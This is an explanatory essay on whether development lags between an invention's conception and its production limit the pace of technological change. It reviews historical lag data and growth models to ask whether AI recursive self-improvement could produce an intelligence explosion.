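# Do development lags limit the pace of technological change, and what do they mean for recursive self-improvement?

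## What is a development lag, and what is the argument from it?

A development lag is the time between the conception of a technology and its first production, which can be months or decades. Some researchers think that AI systems could help build better AI systems, which would help build still better ones, until progress ran far ahead of anything people could manage alone. One reply is that if new technologies take about as long to develop as they always have, and each must wait for the ones before it, then technological change, including progress in AI, cannot speed up without limit.

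### From idea to wide use

In *Technological Rates of Change*, an undated set of slides from Yale University, Graedel gives the example of a "secret communication system" for radio, which the film actress Hedy Lamarr and the musician George Antheil patented in 1942. The US Navy thought it useless. Graedel puts the lag before its application at 50 years, which would place the application around 1992. He adds that the technique, now called "spread spectrum", is the basis of all cell phones. He cites no source for either claim, and the round figure of 50 years looks more like an estimate than a calculation from a particular product's date. The example still shows the difference between the stages.

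Conception is the date when someone first sets out the idea of a technology in a form that could guide work on it. Lamarr and Antheil's 1942 patent did this for their system, so its conception came in 1942 at the latest. Invention is the first working version. Graedel gives no date for this, and a patent doesn't prove that a working version exists. Innovation is the first commercial production or regular practical use of the invention, which Graedel dates to around 1992 for this system. The development lag is the time from conception to innovation, here about 50 years if Graedel's date is right. The diffusion lag is the time from innovation to wide use, in this case in mobile phones.

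Some people use the words differently. Graedel himself applies "invention" to new knowledge, so he can start an "invention-innovation lag" at a patent. A historian who starts at the first working machine will get a shorter lag for the same technology, because the historian doesn't count the years spent getting the machine to work.

Graedel says that diffusion is generally the longest phase. He measures it as the time a technology takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its final level. Colour television took 15 years to displace black-and-white sets in the United States and radio took 25 years to spread through American homes, while coal took 80 years to displace wood in the United States and 110 years worldwide. The full diffusion lag is longer, since this measure leaves out the early period when hardly anyone uses the technology. But development matters more than diffusion for the argument from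 delay, because engineers can often build on a new machine as soon as a few copies exist, without waiting for the public to buy it.

### Shorter clocks

Economists often measure the lag from a point well after conception. In *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, Pakes and Schankerman (1984) estimated the average time between spending a dollar on research and development (R&D) and the start of the revenue it brings in. They did this because they wanted to know how profitable industrial research was for the firms that paid for it, and a later return is worth less. They split the total into a gestation lag, from the start of a project to its completion, and an application lag, from completion to commercial use.

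Pakes and Schankerman took their figures from two older sources. John Rapoport had divided 49 commercialised innovations into five stages: applied research, specification, prototype or pilot plant, tooling and manufacturing facilities, and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing. Pakes and Schankerman treated the start-up stage as the application lag and used the other four to calculate the gestation lag. The gestation lag was 0.82 years in electronics and 2.09 years in machinery, and the application lags were 0.35 and 0.31 years. Leonore Wagner's survey of about 36 firms gave gestation lags of about 1.15 years and longer application lags, of 1.03 years for nondurable goods and 1.47 years for durable goods. For their own purposes, Pakes and Schankerman accepted a total of between 1.2 and 2.5 years.

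The two-year estimate is much shorter than Graedel's 50 years. Part of the difference is surely in the technologies, since Graedel picked a striking case and the economists averaged over many ordinary ones. But the economists also measured the lag from when a firm spends money, which leaves out any years in which an idea lay unused. And they averaged over dollars spent rather than over projects. For example, a project might last ten years, spending a tenth of its budget evenly over the first eight and the rest evenly over the last two. On average, the early spending comes six years before the first revenue and the late spending comes one year before, so the mean lag is 1.5 years (0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1), even though the project took ten. Pakes and Schankerman note a similar pattern in their data. Even the top of their range is considerably shorter than half the time from a project's start to marketing,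 because of how firms spread their spending. Their estimate is therefore compatible with much longer development lags.

The same term can also cover different intervals. *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2019) borrows the phrase "gestation lag" for a study of firms that supply CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It reports a lag of five to eight years between when a firm begins to supply CERN and when it applies for a patent. The study uses the patent application as a sign that the R&D project has ended. The 1984 figures measure a different interval, so comparing them with this result would not show that gestation has become slower.

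### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. He favoured this prospect, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

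Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies the term even when people still do almost all the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a stronger case, "full recursive self-improvement", in which systems build their own successors entirely. Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense can happen without an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid and accelerating rise in AI capability that this process drives.

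Good's passage gives a reason to expect one better machine after another, but no reason to expect them quickly. Suppose that each system is twice as capable as the one before, by whatever measure. Ten rounds of this multiply capability by about a thousand. The same improvement takes ten months if each round takes a month, but a century if each round takes ten years, and few people would call that an explosion.

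Some delay is unavoidable when AI improves AI. Ord compares the process to the howl of a microphone that stands too close to a loudspeaker. Each increase in volume has to travel through the air before the microphone can pick it up and start the next increase. At 30 metres, the sound would rise about every tenth of a second. Many of the steps by which AI could improve AI take far longer, potentially months or years. An AI system might help engineers make faster chips, or design better chips for existing factories. It might also make the training of the next model more efficient, or adjust its own weights, the numbers set during training. These routes take very different amounts of time, and the length of one round, which Ord calls the generation time, strongly affects the growth that can result.

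### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument from development lags goes like this:

1. Development lags have stayed roughly constant, and they will remain so.
2. Each advance must wait until someone has produced the earlier advances on which it builds.
3. So the rate of technological change has a ceiling.
4. For recursive self-improvement to become an intelligence explosion, change must go faster than that ceiling allows.
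5. So recursive self-improvement will not become an intelligence explosion.

If every development lag were 20 years and every advance needed the one before it, at most five successive advances could fit in a century. More money or cleverer engineers would not add a sixth unless they shortened the lags. Several writers defend parts of this argument, but none discussed here defends all of it.

The plainest support for the claim that lags have stayed constant comes from Graedel, who reports, citing Rosegger's 1996 work, that the time between invention and innovation has not shortened. He calls the acceleration of change "more myth than reality" and remarks that "big hits require time!" This is a claim about history, so we can test it by looking at how long development lags have been and whether they have shortened.

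In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) also denies that technology has accelerated, but his argument is about how much changed in a lifetime. He compares his own life, from 1956 on, with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics. He thinks she witnessed more progress than he has. Lags could stay the same while the number of important new technologies rose or fell, so his comparison does not support the premise about lags.

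Constant lags in the historical record would settle only the first half of the premise. Human engineers produced all of those lags, and AI systems might remove the delays caused by people working slowly. Whether lags will stay as they are depends on why development takes time and how much that time can be shortened. In *Thinkism*, an undated essay on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that experiments take calendar time. He coins the word "thinkism" for the belief he is disputing, that intelligence alone can solve problems. He says that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He expects "not much" to happen on the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears.

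Kelly comes closer than the other writers to making the whole argument, but he does not claim that lags are constant, and he hopes that AI will speed up discovery significantly. He is arguing against an instant singularity, in which a new AI designs proteins within hours and has a working nanodevice a few days later. His reasons are good against that schedule but much weaker against an explosion that takes five years, which would leave time for a great many experiments. They also apply more to medicine and particle physics than to software, so they raise the separate question of whether faster AI development would make other technologies arrive sooner.

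The premise that each advance must wait for earlier ones resembles a point about bottlenecks that the philosopher David Thorstad makes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate large amounts of energy, and it is implausible that all of this could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Thorstad argues that even one process that is hard to speed up may delay the whole of recursive self-improvement. In his example, if nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes become faster and the rest do not, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Such a bottleneck can exist even if no lag is constant, and a tenfold gain is still large.

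The waiting premise also fits some technologies better than others. A new chip design does not help AI until a factory has made the chips. But a laboratory can use a better AI model to develop the next one as soon as the model is trained, before selling it to anyone. The successor then has to wait only for a working version, so the part of the development lag between a working version and commercial production does not delay it.

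The least disputed premise is that an intelligence explosion needs very fast change, since the people who predict explosions say so themselves. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Development lags of decades would make such growth impossible, but lags of a few weeks might not. Whether lags prevent an explosion therefore depends on how short they must become for recursive self-improvement to run away, how long they are in AI development now, whether AI assistance has already shortened them, and whether a very large number of AI researchers could do so. People can doubt an explosion without assuming that lags are constant. Ord, who has worked out much of the mathematics of delay, told Wiblin (2026) in an interview that recursive self-improvement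 probably will not cause an intelligence explosion, though he does not rule one out.

Whether constant lags would cap the pace of technological change is a question of logic that doesn't require historical data. Lags of 20 years would limit how many advances can follow one another in a century. It is less clear that they would limit how large each advance is or how many lines of development can go on at once. The word "rate" in the argument could refer to any of these three things.

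## If lags were constant, would that cap the pace of change?

A constant development lag would fix how long each project takes, but it would not by itself cap the pace of change, which also depends heavily on whether projects have to wait for one another.

### Independent projects

If new products do not depend on one another, a constant development lag delays an increase in output but does not limit it. Suppose every product takes 15 years to develop. A country that starts one project a year will get one new product a year. If it increases that to ten projects a year, it will still get one product a year for the next 15 years, and then ten. It will eventually have 150 projects under way instead of 15, so it will need about ten times as many engineers and laboratories, but nobody will have to work faster.

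Similarly, if the number of projects started rises by 5% a year, the number of new products also rises by 5% a year, despite the lag. Output is always about half of what it would be without the lag, because each year's products come from projects started 15 years earlier, when about half as many were started (1.05^15 ≈ 2.1).

The drug industry comes fairly close to this case, since companies can usually develop one drug without waiting for another. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (2020) reports that the time between permission to begin clinical trials and approval by the FDA, the US drug regulator, stayed at about eight years from 1983 to 2017. Approvals averaged 34 a year in the 1990s, 25 in the 2000s and 41 from 2010 to 2018. Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024) divided the years differently in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug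 and biologic approvals* and found a steadier rise: 23.1 approvals a year before a 1992 law on drug review, 29.8 between that law and a second one in 2012, and 45.0 from then until 2022.

The eight years cover only part of the development lag, since they leave out the laboratory work before the trials. Estimates of the clinical part also vary. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives about 10.5 years from the first trials to approval for 2011–2020. A shorter lag does not seem to explain the recent rise in approvals. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites figures from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development showing that average clinical time rose from 83.1 months for drugs approved in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months for those approved in 2014–2018. If the lag did not shrink, the extra approvals must have come from more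 projects or a higher success rate. Easier standards may have raised the success rate, since the share of new approvals that rested on at least two pivotal trials fell from 80.6% in 1995–1997 to 52.8% in 2015–2017.

Extra projects may be worth less than the first ones. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams may duplicate each other's work. This limit on dividing up research would exist even if every project took a week.

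### Chains of generations

The argument that lags cap the pace of change is much stronger when each generation of a technology depends on the one before it. If each generation performs *g* times as well as the last and the lag is *T* years, performance grows each year by a factor of *g* to the power 1/*T*, because growth at that rate multiplies performance by *g* over *T* years.

| Improvement per generation | Yearly growth with a 15-year lag | Yearly growth with a 7.5-year lag |
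|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.7% | 9.7% |
| 4 times | 9.7% | 20.3% |
| 10 times | 16.6% | 35.9% |
| 100 times | 35.9% | 84.8% |

A fixed lag limits the number of generations in a period but not the gain from each one. With a 15-year lag, ten generations take 150 years, whether performance doubles each time, for a total gain of about a thousandfold, or quadruples, for a total gain of about a millionfold. Quadrupling in each generation instead of doubling has the same effect on growth as halving the lag. Ord gives the example of a feedback loop that doubles its input in one second, which has the same doubling time as one that quadruples its input in two seconds.

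Growth can speed up even if the lag stays the same. In one of Ord's examples, a system's capability rises in each round by the square of its current level, so it goes from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806. With 15-year rounds, yearly growth would be 7.6% in the first round, 13.9% in the second and 28.5% in the third. Ord shows that growth of this kind eventually overtakes every exponential curve, though it never becomes infinite by a fixed date, which would require the rounds to shorten towards zero. The example is only arithmetic, and engineers may never manage such gains, but it shows that a constant lag does not logically imply a constant growth rate.

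Constant lags do cap the pace of change if the gain per round is also fixed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI systems that help with AI research and tracks the effect of a small extra improvement in one of them. Its recursive reproduction number, R, is the amount by which an improvement raises later research productivity, divided by the amount by which research gets harder as capability rises. If R is above 1, the extra improvement grows from one cycle to the next. More money, computing power and researchers make it grow faster, but its growth rate cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, where τ is the time an improvement takes to produce a better research system. With R = 2 and a cycle of 15 years, the limit is the 4.7% a year shown in the table.

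Burtsev's result comes closest to proving that constant lags cap growth, but it requires R to stay fixed. In his own model R falls as research gets harder, while a major scientific advance may raise it. R also depends on how well improvements spread. Suppose an improvement in either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 times as much further improvement in the same laboratory and 0.6 times as much in the other. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but together they have an R of 1.2.

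Delays have a milder effect in some models of economic growth. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) describes a model, based on work by Bambi in 2008, in which new factories and machines become productive only after a fixed time. The delay is in building things rather than developing them, but the compounding is similar because the output of existing machines pays for new ones. Suppose that people always invest the same share of output, and that capital would grow at a continuous rate of 10% a year without the delay. With a 15-year delay, the growth rate *x* satisfies *x* = 0.10 × e^(−15*x*), which gives 4.8% a year. If the machines were ten times as productive, growth would be 100% a year without the delay and 13.4% with it. The delay removes most of the benefit of higher productivity, but growth can still exceed any given rate if productivity rises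 far enough.

Shorter delays slow growth less. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers an economy that AI has fully automated, with investment delays probably on the order of a few years. It calculates that delays reduce the growth rate to roughly 60% of what it would otherwise be. That is a large reduction, but growth that would have been 50% a year would still be about 30%.

### Real chains and overlapping work

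Machine tools are probably the clearest historical chain. Around 1800 the English engineer Henry Maudslay built a metal lathe that could cut accurate screw threads. A long screw guides the lathe's cutting tool, so a lathe with a better screw can cut better screws, which can then go into new lathes. Computers form another chain, because engineers use existing computers to design the chips for new ones.

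Most technologies are less tightly linked than these. A better clock doesn't need a better steam engine, although both may benefit from better metalworking. Even when each generation of a technology depends on the previous one, it rarely needs it throughout its development. Chip designers can start a new chip on their existing computers while a factory is still preparing to make the previous one.

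Suppose each generation takes 15 years to develop but needs its predecessor only for the last three. Engineers can do the first 12 years of work before the predecessor is finished. Eventually, a new generation appears every three years, with five in development at any time. If each one doubles performance, performance grows 26% a year rather than 4.7%, even though each generation still takes 15 years to develop. The *T* in the formula must therefore be the interval between generations, which equals the development lag only when no work overlaps.

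Work in parallel can also raise the gain per round. Suppose a machine has five parts that separate teams can improve, and doubling the performance of any one part doubles that of the whole machine. A round that doubles all five then improves the machine 32-fold. With 15-year rounds that don't overlap, that also gives growth of 26% a year. The gains from real parts seldom multiply this neatly, but this is one way more engineers could speed up a chain without shortening any of its steps.

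Patent citations give a rough idea of the interval between generations. *Measuring the Pace of Technological Progress* (Kayal, 1999) uses the median age of the patents that a new patent cites, on the theory that inventors in a fast-moving field build on recent work. For American semiconductor patents, this age averaged 5.6 years in 1979–1984 and 5.5 years in 1989–1994. Kayal describes semiconductor progress over these decades as astounding, so performance kept rising quickly while the interval hardly changed.

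In high-temperature superconductors, discovered in 1986, the median age of cited patents fell from 10.2 years in 1989 to 3.9 in 1994. But the early values are erratic, as the 1988 figure was only 1.8. Inventors may also cite a patent for many reasons besides building directly on it.

### Lienhard's measurements

If constant lags capped the pace of change, technologies should have improved at about the same rate for centuries. In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (1979), Lienhard, a professor of mechanical engineering, tested how those rates had changed for 14 technologies. For each, he chose a quality that engineers had been trying to improve, such as the accuracy of clocks. He left out size for its own sake, such as the span of bridges, and technologies that a few inventions could complete. He then calculated how many times better each technology became in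 30 years, roughly an inventor's working life. The last column below converts his figures into yearly growth.

| Technology and quality | Period | Improvement in 30 years | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95 times | 2% |
| Steam power, thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5 times | 3% |
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86 times | 2% |
| Low temperatures, coldness | 1860–1936 | 21.5 times | 11% |
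| Electric light, light per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4 times | 6% |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets, height | 1926–1957 | 807 times | 25% |
| Computers, calculating speed | 1945–1970 | 1 trillion times | about 150% |
| Integrated circuits, number of components | 1959–1976 | 2 billion times | about 104% |

Technologies that began before the 1830s roughly doubled in quality over a working life. After that, the later a technology began, the faster it tended to improve. Lienhard measured this with a time constant, the time a technology takes to improve by a factor of about 2.7. It was around 40 years for technologies that began before 1832, and for later ones it fell exponentially, to little more than a year for computers. In his view, advances in technology had begun to lead to further advances, because engineers who saw rapid improvement came to demand it. He connects the change with the rise of professional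 engineers and industrial research laboratories.

Lienhard also found that each technology improved at a constant rate once serious work on it had begun. Land transport kept improving at about 2% a year while the overall pace increased. That increase came entirely from new technologies that started at a higher rate.

The general finding is based on only fourteen technologies, and rockets, particle accelerators and computers are hardly typical of the twentieth century. A sample with more everyday modern technologies, such as ploughs and shoes, would probably show less acceleration. Some of the periods are also short. The figure for integrated circuits, for example, projects 17 years of data over 30. Extending Lienhard's trend also gives rates that are hard to believe for new technologies in general. He calculated that a technology invented in 1979 should improve by a factor of 2.7 every eight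 months, and on the same curve one invented in 2026 would improve more than 200-fold a year.

The results also depend on the choice of scale. For low temperatures, Lienhard used the inverse of absolute temperature, which rises without limit as the temperature approaches absolute zero. On that scale, progress between 1860 and 1908 was about 250-fold. If he had counted degrees below room temperature, it would have been about 4.5-fold. Ord raises the same problem for AI, using chess programs as an example. Their progress has been roughly linear in Elo points, the standard rating for players, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A change of scale would not remove the whole difference between clocks and computers, but the exact rates are less reliable than the direction.

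### Could lags have stayed constant while improvement sped up?

Lienhard's findings are compatible with constant lags, because he measured improvement, not development time. If each round of development took 15 years, a 30-year working life would contain two rounds. Clocks would then have improved by a factor of 1.4 per round, low temperatures by about 4.6, rockets by 28 and computers by a million, all of which the formula allows.

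The computer figure makes it very unlikely that each 15-year round of development finished before the next began, because that would have required a single design a million times faster than its predecessor. Engineers made many smaller, successive advances instead. Either the lags were much shorter than 15 years or the work overlapped heavily, but Lienhard's data are not enough to tell which.

Either answer is a problem for the argument from lags. If lags shortened after the 1830s, its first premise is false. If they stayed constant, as Graedel believes, improvement still sped up enormously, so constant lags did not cap it. A defender of the argument could reply that the older technologies had not yet come near the cap. But then the cap is at least as high as the rate at which early computers improved, which is much faster than anything most people would call slow.

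The steady rate within each technology is more favourable to the argument, since we would expect it if each technology had its own fixed interval between generations and its own fixed gain per generation. If AI behaved like land transport or clocks, it would keep to whatever rate it started with. But Lienhard's explanation is that society gets used to a certain pace and neither demands nor accepts a faster one. Because this explanation is about people's expectations, it gives no reason to think a faster pace is impossible.

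### What the argument needs

Constant lags imply a ceiling on growth only if each generation depends on the one before it and there is a minimum interval between generations, which is a stronger condition than a minimum development lag. The gain per generation must also be limited, including gains from improving several parts at once. Such a limit may well exist, since research often gets harder as a field advances and engineers can plan only so far beyond the machines they understand. But it would depend on how difficult research is, and can't be inferred from the length of lags.

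The ceiling on growth also has to be low enough to rule out an intelligence explosion. If each generation at most doubles performance and generations are a month apart, performance could still grow 4,096-fold in a year.

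## How long have development lags been, and have they shortened?

Well-known inventions have taken roughly 10 to 20 years on average to go from conception to first production, but individual lags range from about a month to almost 80 years. One study gives some reason to think that lags have shortened. Several lists of inventions also seem to show that lags have become much shorter since the nineteenth century, but much of that trend comes from the way people sort the lists.

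### Enos's inventions

Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, dated 35 inventions, from Newcomen's steam engine of 1705 to the long-playing record of 1945. For each, he measured the interval from "the earliest conception of the product in substantially its commercial form" to the first commercial use or sale. He calls the first date "invention", but it is closer to conception, so his interval is nearly the same as the development lag.

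The average lag was 13.6 years, but the median was 8, because a few very slow inventions pull the average up. The fluorescent lamp took 79 years, the gyrocompass 56 and the mechanical cotton picker 53. Television took 22 years, the jet engine 14, and nylon and Watt's steam engine 11 each, while Freon refrigerants took only one.

Enos theorized that development lags should follow a bell curve if bringing an invention to market takes many independent steps, one after another, each lasting a random amount of time. The lags of his 35 inventions do not fit this pattern. They averaged 13.6 years, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 16.3 years. A bell curve with that average and spread would give a fifth of inventions a lag below zero.

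Lags varied less within a single industry. Enos also studied nine processes for "cracking" heavy oil into petrol, and traced them to 11 inventions with lags of 3 to 24 years. He gives their average as 11.0 years, though the figures in his table average 10.5. These lags hardly changed over time. The seven inventions behind the processes introduced from 1913 to 1922 took 10.3 years on average, and the four behind those introduced from 1936 to 1950 took 10.8.

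People may work on a process for only part of a long lag. Fluid Catalytic Cracking, one of the nine processes, has a lag of 13 years, from 1929, when the consultant W. W. Odell applied for a patent on its central idea, to 1942, when the first plant opened. The oil companies did most of the development work in the last five of those years.

### Evidence that lags have shortened

The economist Wassily Leontief claimed that the lag between pure science and its engineering application had progressively shortened. He said the steam engine took nearly a hundred years to become established, electric power less than fifty and the internal combustion engine only thirty, while the vacuum tube reached almost every American home within fifteen. But these figures include the time each technology took to spread after it was first produced, so they can't show whether development became faster.

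Frank Lynn's study of 20 major innovations is better evidence. A US government commission reported his results in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). Lynn divided each lag into two parts. The incubation period ran from the basic discovery, and proof that it was technically feasible, until someone recognised its commercial potential and committed money to it. Commercial development ran from then until the first product. The table gives his averages in years. Its last two columns regroup Enos's inventions into the same date ranges, by when each first came into commercial use.

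| Period | Lynn: incubation | Lynn: commercial development | Lynn: total | Enos: mean lag | Enos: median lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 | 17.0 | 8 |
| 1920–1944 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 14.7 | 7.5 |
| 1945–1964 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 9.3 | 12 |

Lynn's total fell by 23 years, and 21 of those came from the incubation period. The commission wrote that every step had become faster, but its table shows that commercial development was slightly slower between the wars than before the First World War, and only two years faster after 1945 than before the First World War. If Lynn is right, companies became much quicker to take up a discovery but only a little quicker to turn it into a product.

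Enos's average lags also fall, though by much less, and his median lags do not fall. Only three of his inventions belong to the last period. His lags are shorter than Lynn's in every period, probably because a basic discovery often comes years before anyone thinks of a product that uses it.

Lynn's sample is also small, with twenty innovations in total and only about seven for each period, and the kinds of innovation may have changed between periods. Consumer products took 20 years on average and industrial ones 34. Federally funded innovations took 19 years and privately funded ones 31. If the post-war group contained more consumer products or more government projects, its average would have been lower even if no kind of innovation had become faster. By Lynn's averages, a complete switch from industrial to consumer products would account for 14 years of the 23-year drop. Government funding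 might account for some of the rest, but the commission did not publish the mix in each period.

The commission also reported a survey in which the economist Edwin Mansfield found an average of about 14 years between invention and innovation for 12 innovations in four industries. The commission accepted that lags had shortened but warned that "no small number of case studies can be conclusive".

### Why recent lags look short

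A list in *How Is Science Done?*, an undated textbook chapter, shows how easily a false trend can appear. It gives dates of conception and "realization" for 18 innovations, with lags of 56 years for photography, 32 for the heart pacemaker, 12 for nylon and 2 for the instant camera. The mean lag for all 18 is 19 years and the median is 15.5.

Of 18 innovations, those conceived before 1930 took 24.6 years on average, and those conceived later took 10.0. Sorting the same innovations by when they were finished gives a smaller drop, from 22.9 years for those finished before 1940 to 15.8 for the rest. Most of that drop is due to photography, without which the earlier group averages 18.2 years.

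Sorting by conception date exaggerates the fall because of truncation, since ideas still unfinished when the list is compiled cannot appear on it. The latest date in the chapter is 1982. An idea from 1908 could take 70 years and still be on such a list, but an idea from 1972, such as making drugs with recombinant DNA, could appear only if it took about ten years or less.

Suppose half of all ideas take 5 years to develop and the other half take 35, so the true average is always 20 years. A list of finished ideas compiled in 1985 would show this average for ideas from before 1950. But it would include only the five-year ideas from between 1950 and 1980, so the average lag would seem to have fallen from 20 years to 5.

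The same thing happens when lags vary more smoothly. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which short lags are common and very long ones rare, and the true average is always *m* years, then ideas conceived *D* years before someone compiles the list will have an average visible lag of

*m* − *D* / (e^(*D*/*m*) − 1).

If the true average lag were 15 years, ideas from 50 years before the list would appear to take an average of 13.2 years, those from 20 years before 7.8 years, and those from 10 years before 4.4 years.

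Truncation also affects nine cases from the research institute Battelle that Klein (1977) reprinted in *From Invention to Commercialization*. They include the oral contraceptive, hybrid corn and the videotape recorder, and took 18.2 years on average. The table shows how the average lag changes in all three lists when we sort them each way.

| List | Sorted by conception | Sorted by completion |
|---|---|---|
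| *How Is Science Done?*, 18 cases | 24.6 years before 1930, 10.0 from 1930 | 22.9 years before 1940, 15.8 from 1940 |
| Battelle, 9 cases | 22.2 years before 1940, 10.3 from 1950 | 17.0 years up to 1956, 19.8 from 1959 |
| Enos, inventions since 1800 | 32.8 years before 1900, 8.3 from 1900 | 17.0 years before 1920, 13.9 from 1920 |

Sorting inventions by when they were conceived makes lags appear to fall by more than half in every list. Sorting them by when they were completed gives a modest fall in two lists and a small rise in the third. Enos's list, for example, could not include an idea conceived in 1900 that took 79 years, as the fluorescent lamp did, because it would have been finished in 1979, long after he published. His figures also don't show a steady decline from slow early inventions, since his five eighteenth-century inventions, all steam engines or spinning machines, took only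 6.4 years on average.

Sorting by completion date is better but still biased. In the earlier example, half of ideas take 5 years and half take 35. If the number of new ideas doubles in 1945, twice as many quick ideas reach the market between 1950 and 1980 as before, but no more slow ones, because those date from before the increase. The average lag of finished products therefore falls from 20 years to 15, even though no idea is developed any faster.

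This may have affected Lynn's figures. He seems to have grouped innovations by when commercial development began, so ordinary truncation cannot easily explain the fall in lags he found. But rapid growth in research after the Second World War could have produced some of that fall by adding many recent ideas that were developed quickly.

### Disputed dates

The lists disagree about when inventions began and when they were finished. Enos dates xerography, the process used in photocopiers, from 1937 to 1950, a lag of 13 years. *How Is Science Done?* gives a start date of 1935 and a lag of 15 years. Battelle dates it from 1937 to 1959, a lag of 22 years. Klein also describes a version in which the inventor, Chester Carlson, began work in 1934 and the business first broke even between 1955 and 1957. Even then, customers were using the machines to make printing plates, and the office copier Carlson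 had wanted took another five years. These dates may all be reasonable, because they refer to different events.

Conception dates are harder to establish than dates of first sale, because ideas rarely have a clear beginning. Enos traces radar to work in 1922 and gives it a lag of 13 years, while the textbook *How Is Science Done?* goes back to 1907 and gives 32. For cellophane, which Enos left out, the textbook and Klein both give a lag of 12 years, but over different periods. The textbook has it conceived in 1900 and realised in 1912, while Klein has it invented in 1912 and successful in 1924.

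Crease-resistant fabric is a clearer case. Enos and Klein both took their dates from *The Sources of Invention*, a book of case histories by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, and both say the fabric reached the market in 1932. But Enos counts from 1918, when a company's scientists began to pursue the idea, and gets a lag of 14 years, while Klein counts from 1929 and gets three.

*How Is Science Done?* names no source for its dates. Its entries for the pacemaker, hybrid corn and the videotape recorder match Battelle's exactly, so they probably come from Battelle or from something based on it. The source of the other 15 entries is unclear, and several of them conflict with Enos. For example, the textbook gives a lag of 16 years for the self-winding watch, while Enos gives six.

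Errors like these may differ between old and new inventions, which would make them matter more than random errors. Historians have had longer to find forerunners of an old invention, and each forerunner they accept lengthens the lag. The fluorescent lamp's lag is 79 years only if we count from Becquerel's work in 1859. Enos describes his choice of starting points for the refining processes as "quite arbitrary".

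### Failures and famous cases

All these lists contain only inventions that succeeded. Enos chose his refining processes because they were successful, and chose his 35 inventions partly because their dates were easy to find. An idea that people gave up on, or are still working on, has no date of first production, so its lag can't be measured. Leaving such ideas out makes development look faster than someone starting a project can expect, since the project may never be finished.

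Famous cases are also more likely to get onto a list, and an invention may be famous because its development was unusually slow or fast. A 79-year struggle, or the use of X-rays in medicine within about a month of their discovery, is more memorable than an ordinary product that took nine years. This selection bias probably exaggerates the variation in lags, but its effect on the average is hard to guess.

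Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying all the products that reach the market in a given period. Klein cites an industry study of this kind on agricultural chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency registered in 1974–75. Companies had discovered them an average of 97 months, or about eight years, before registration. The study leaves out the failures, but nobody had to decide which chemicals were important enough to include. A series of such studies over several decades would be much better evidence on whether lags have shortened than another list of famous inventions.

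### Which figures can be compared?

Klein was director of licensing at the chemical company Monsanto, and he used long lags to argue against shortening the life of patents. He concluded that an important innovation usually takes 10 to 25 years and that this had not changed much. He generally measured up to the point when a product's yearly income covers its yearly costs, which comes after first production, so his figures overstate the development lag.

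He also overstates one result, writing that fewer than half of 20 major chemical innovations took less than ten years, when his table shows that 11 did. The average for all 20 was 10.1 years. Seven of Monsanto's own projects took 12 years on average, ranging from 6 for AstroTurf door mats to 22 for a group of chemicals called polyelectrolytes.

| Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average lag |
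|---|---|---|---|
| Enos, 35 inventions | Conception | First commercial use | 13.6 years |
| Enos, 11 refining inventions | Conception | First commercial use | 10.5 years |
| Lynn, 20 innovations | Basic discovery | First product | 14 to 37 years, by period |
| Mansfield, 12 innovations | Invention | First commercial use | About 14 years |
| Klein, 20 chemical innovations | Invention | Commercial success | 10.1 years |
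| Klein, 7 Monsanto projects | Conception | Commercial success | 12 years |
| Battelle, 9 innovations | Conception | First realization | 18.2 years |
| Textbook, 18 innovations | Conception | "Realization" | 19 years |

Enos's two samples measure lags in the same way, so we can compare them directly. The average lag was slightly shorter in refining than in industry in general, but the median was longer, at 11 years for refining and 8 for the 35 inventions. The Battelle and textbook lists are similar partly because they share three cases. Lynn's averages are useful only for comparing one of his periods with another. For example, the difference between his 37 years for the early twentieth century and Monsanto's 12 years doesn't show that development had become three times as fast.

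### From research to products and patents

Other studies measure the lag from a scientific result rather than from an idea for a product. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, asked 76 large American companies about the products and processes they introduced between 1975 and 1985. The companies said that about 11% of the products and 9% of the processes would have been developed much later, or not at all, without recent academic research. These reached first commercial use an average of about seven years after the academic finding.

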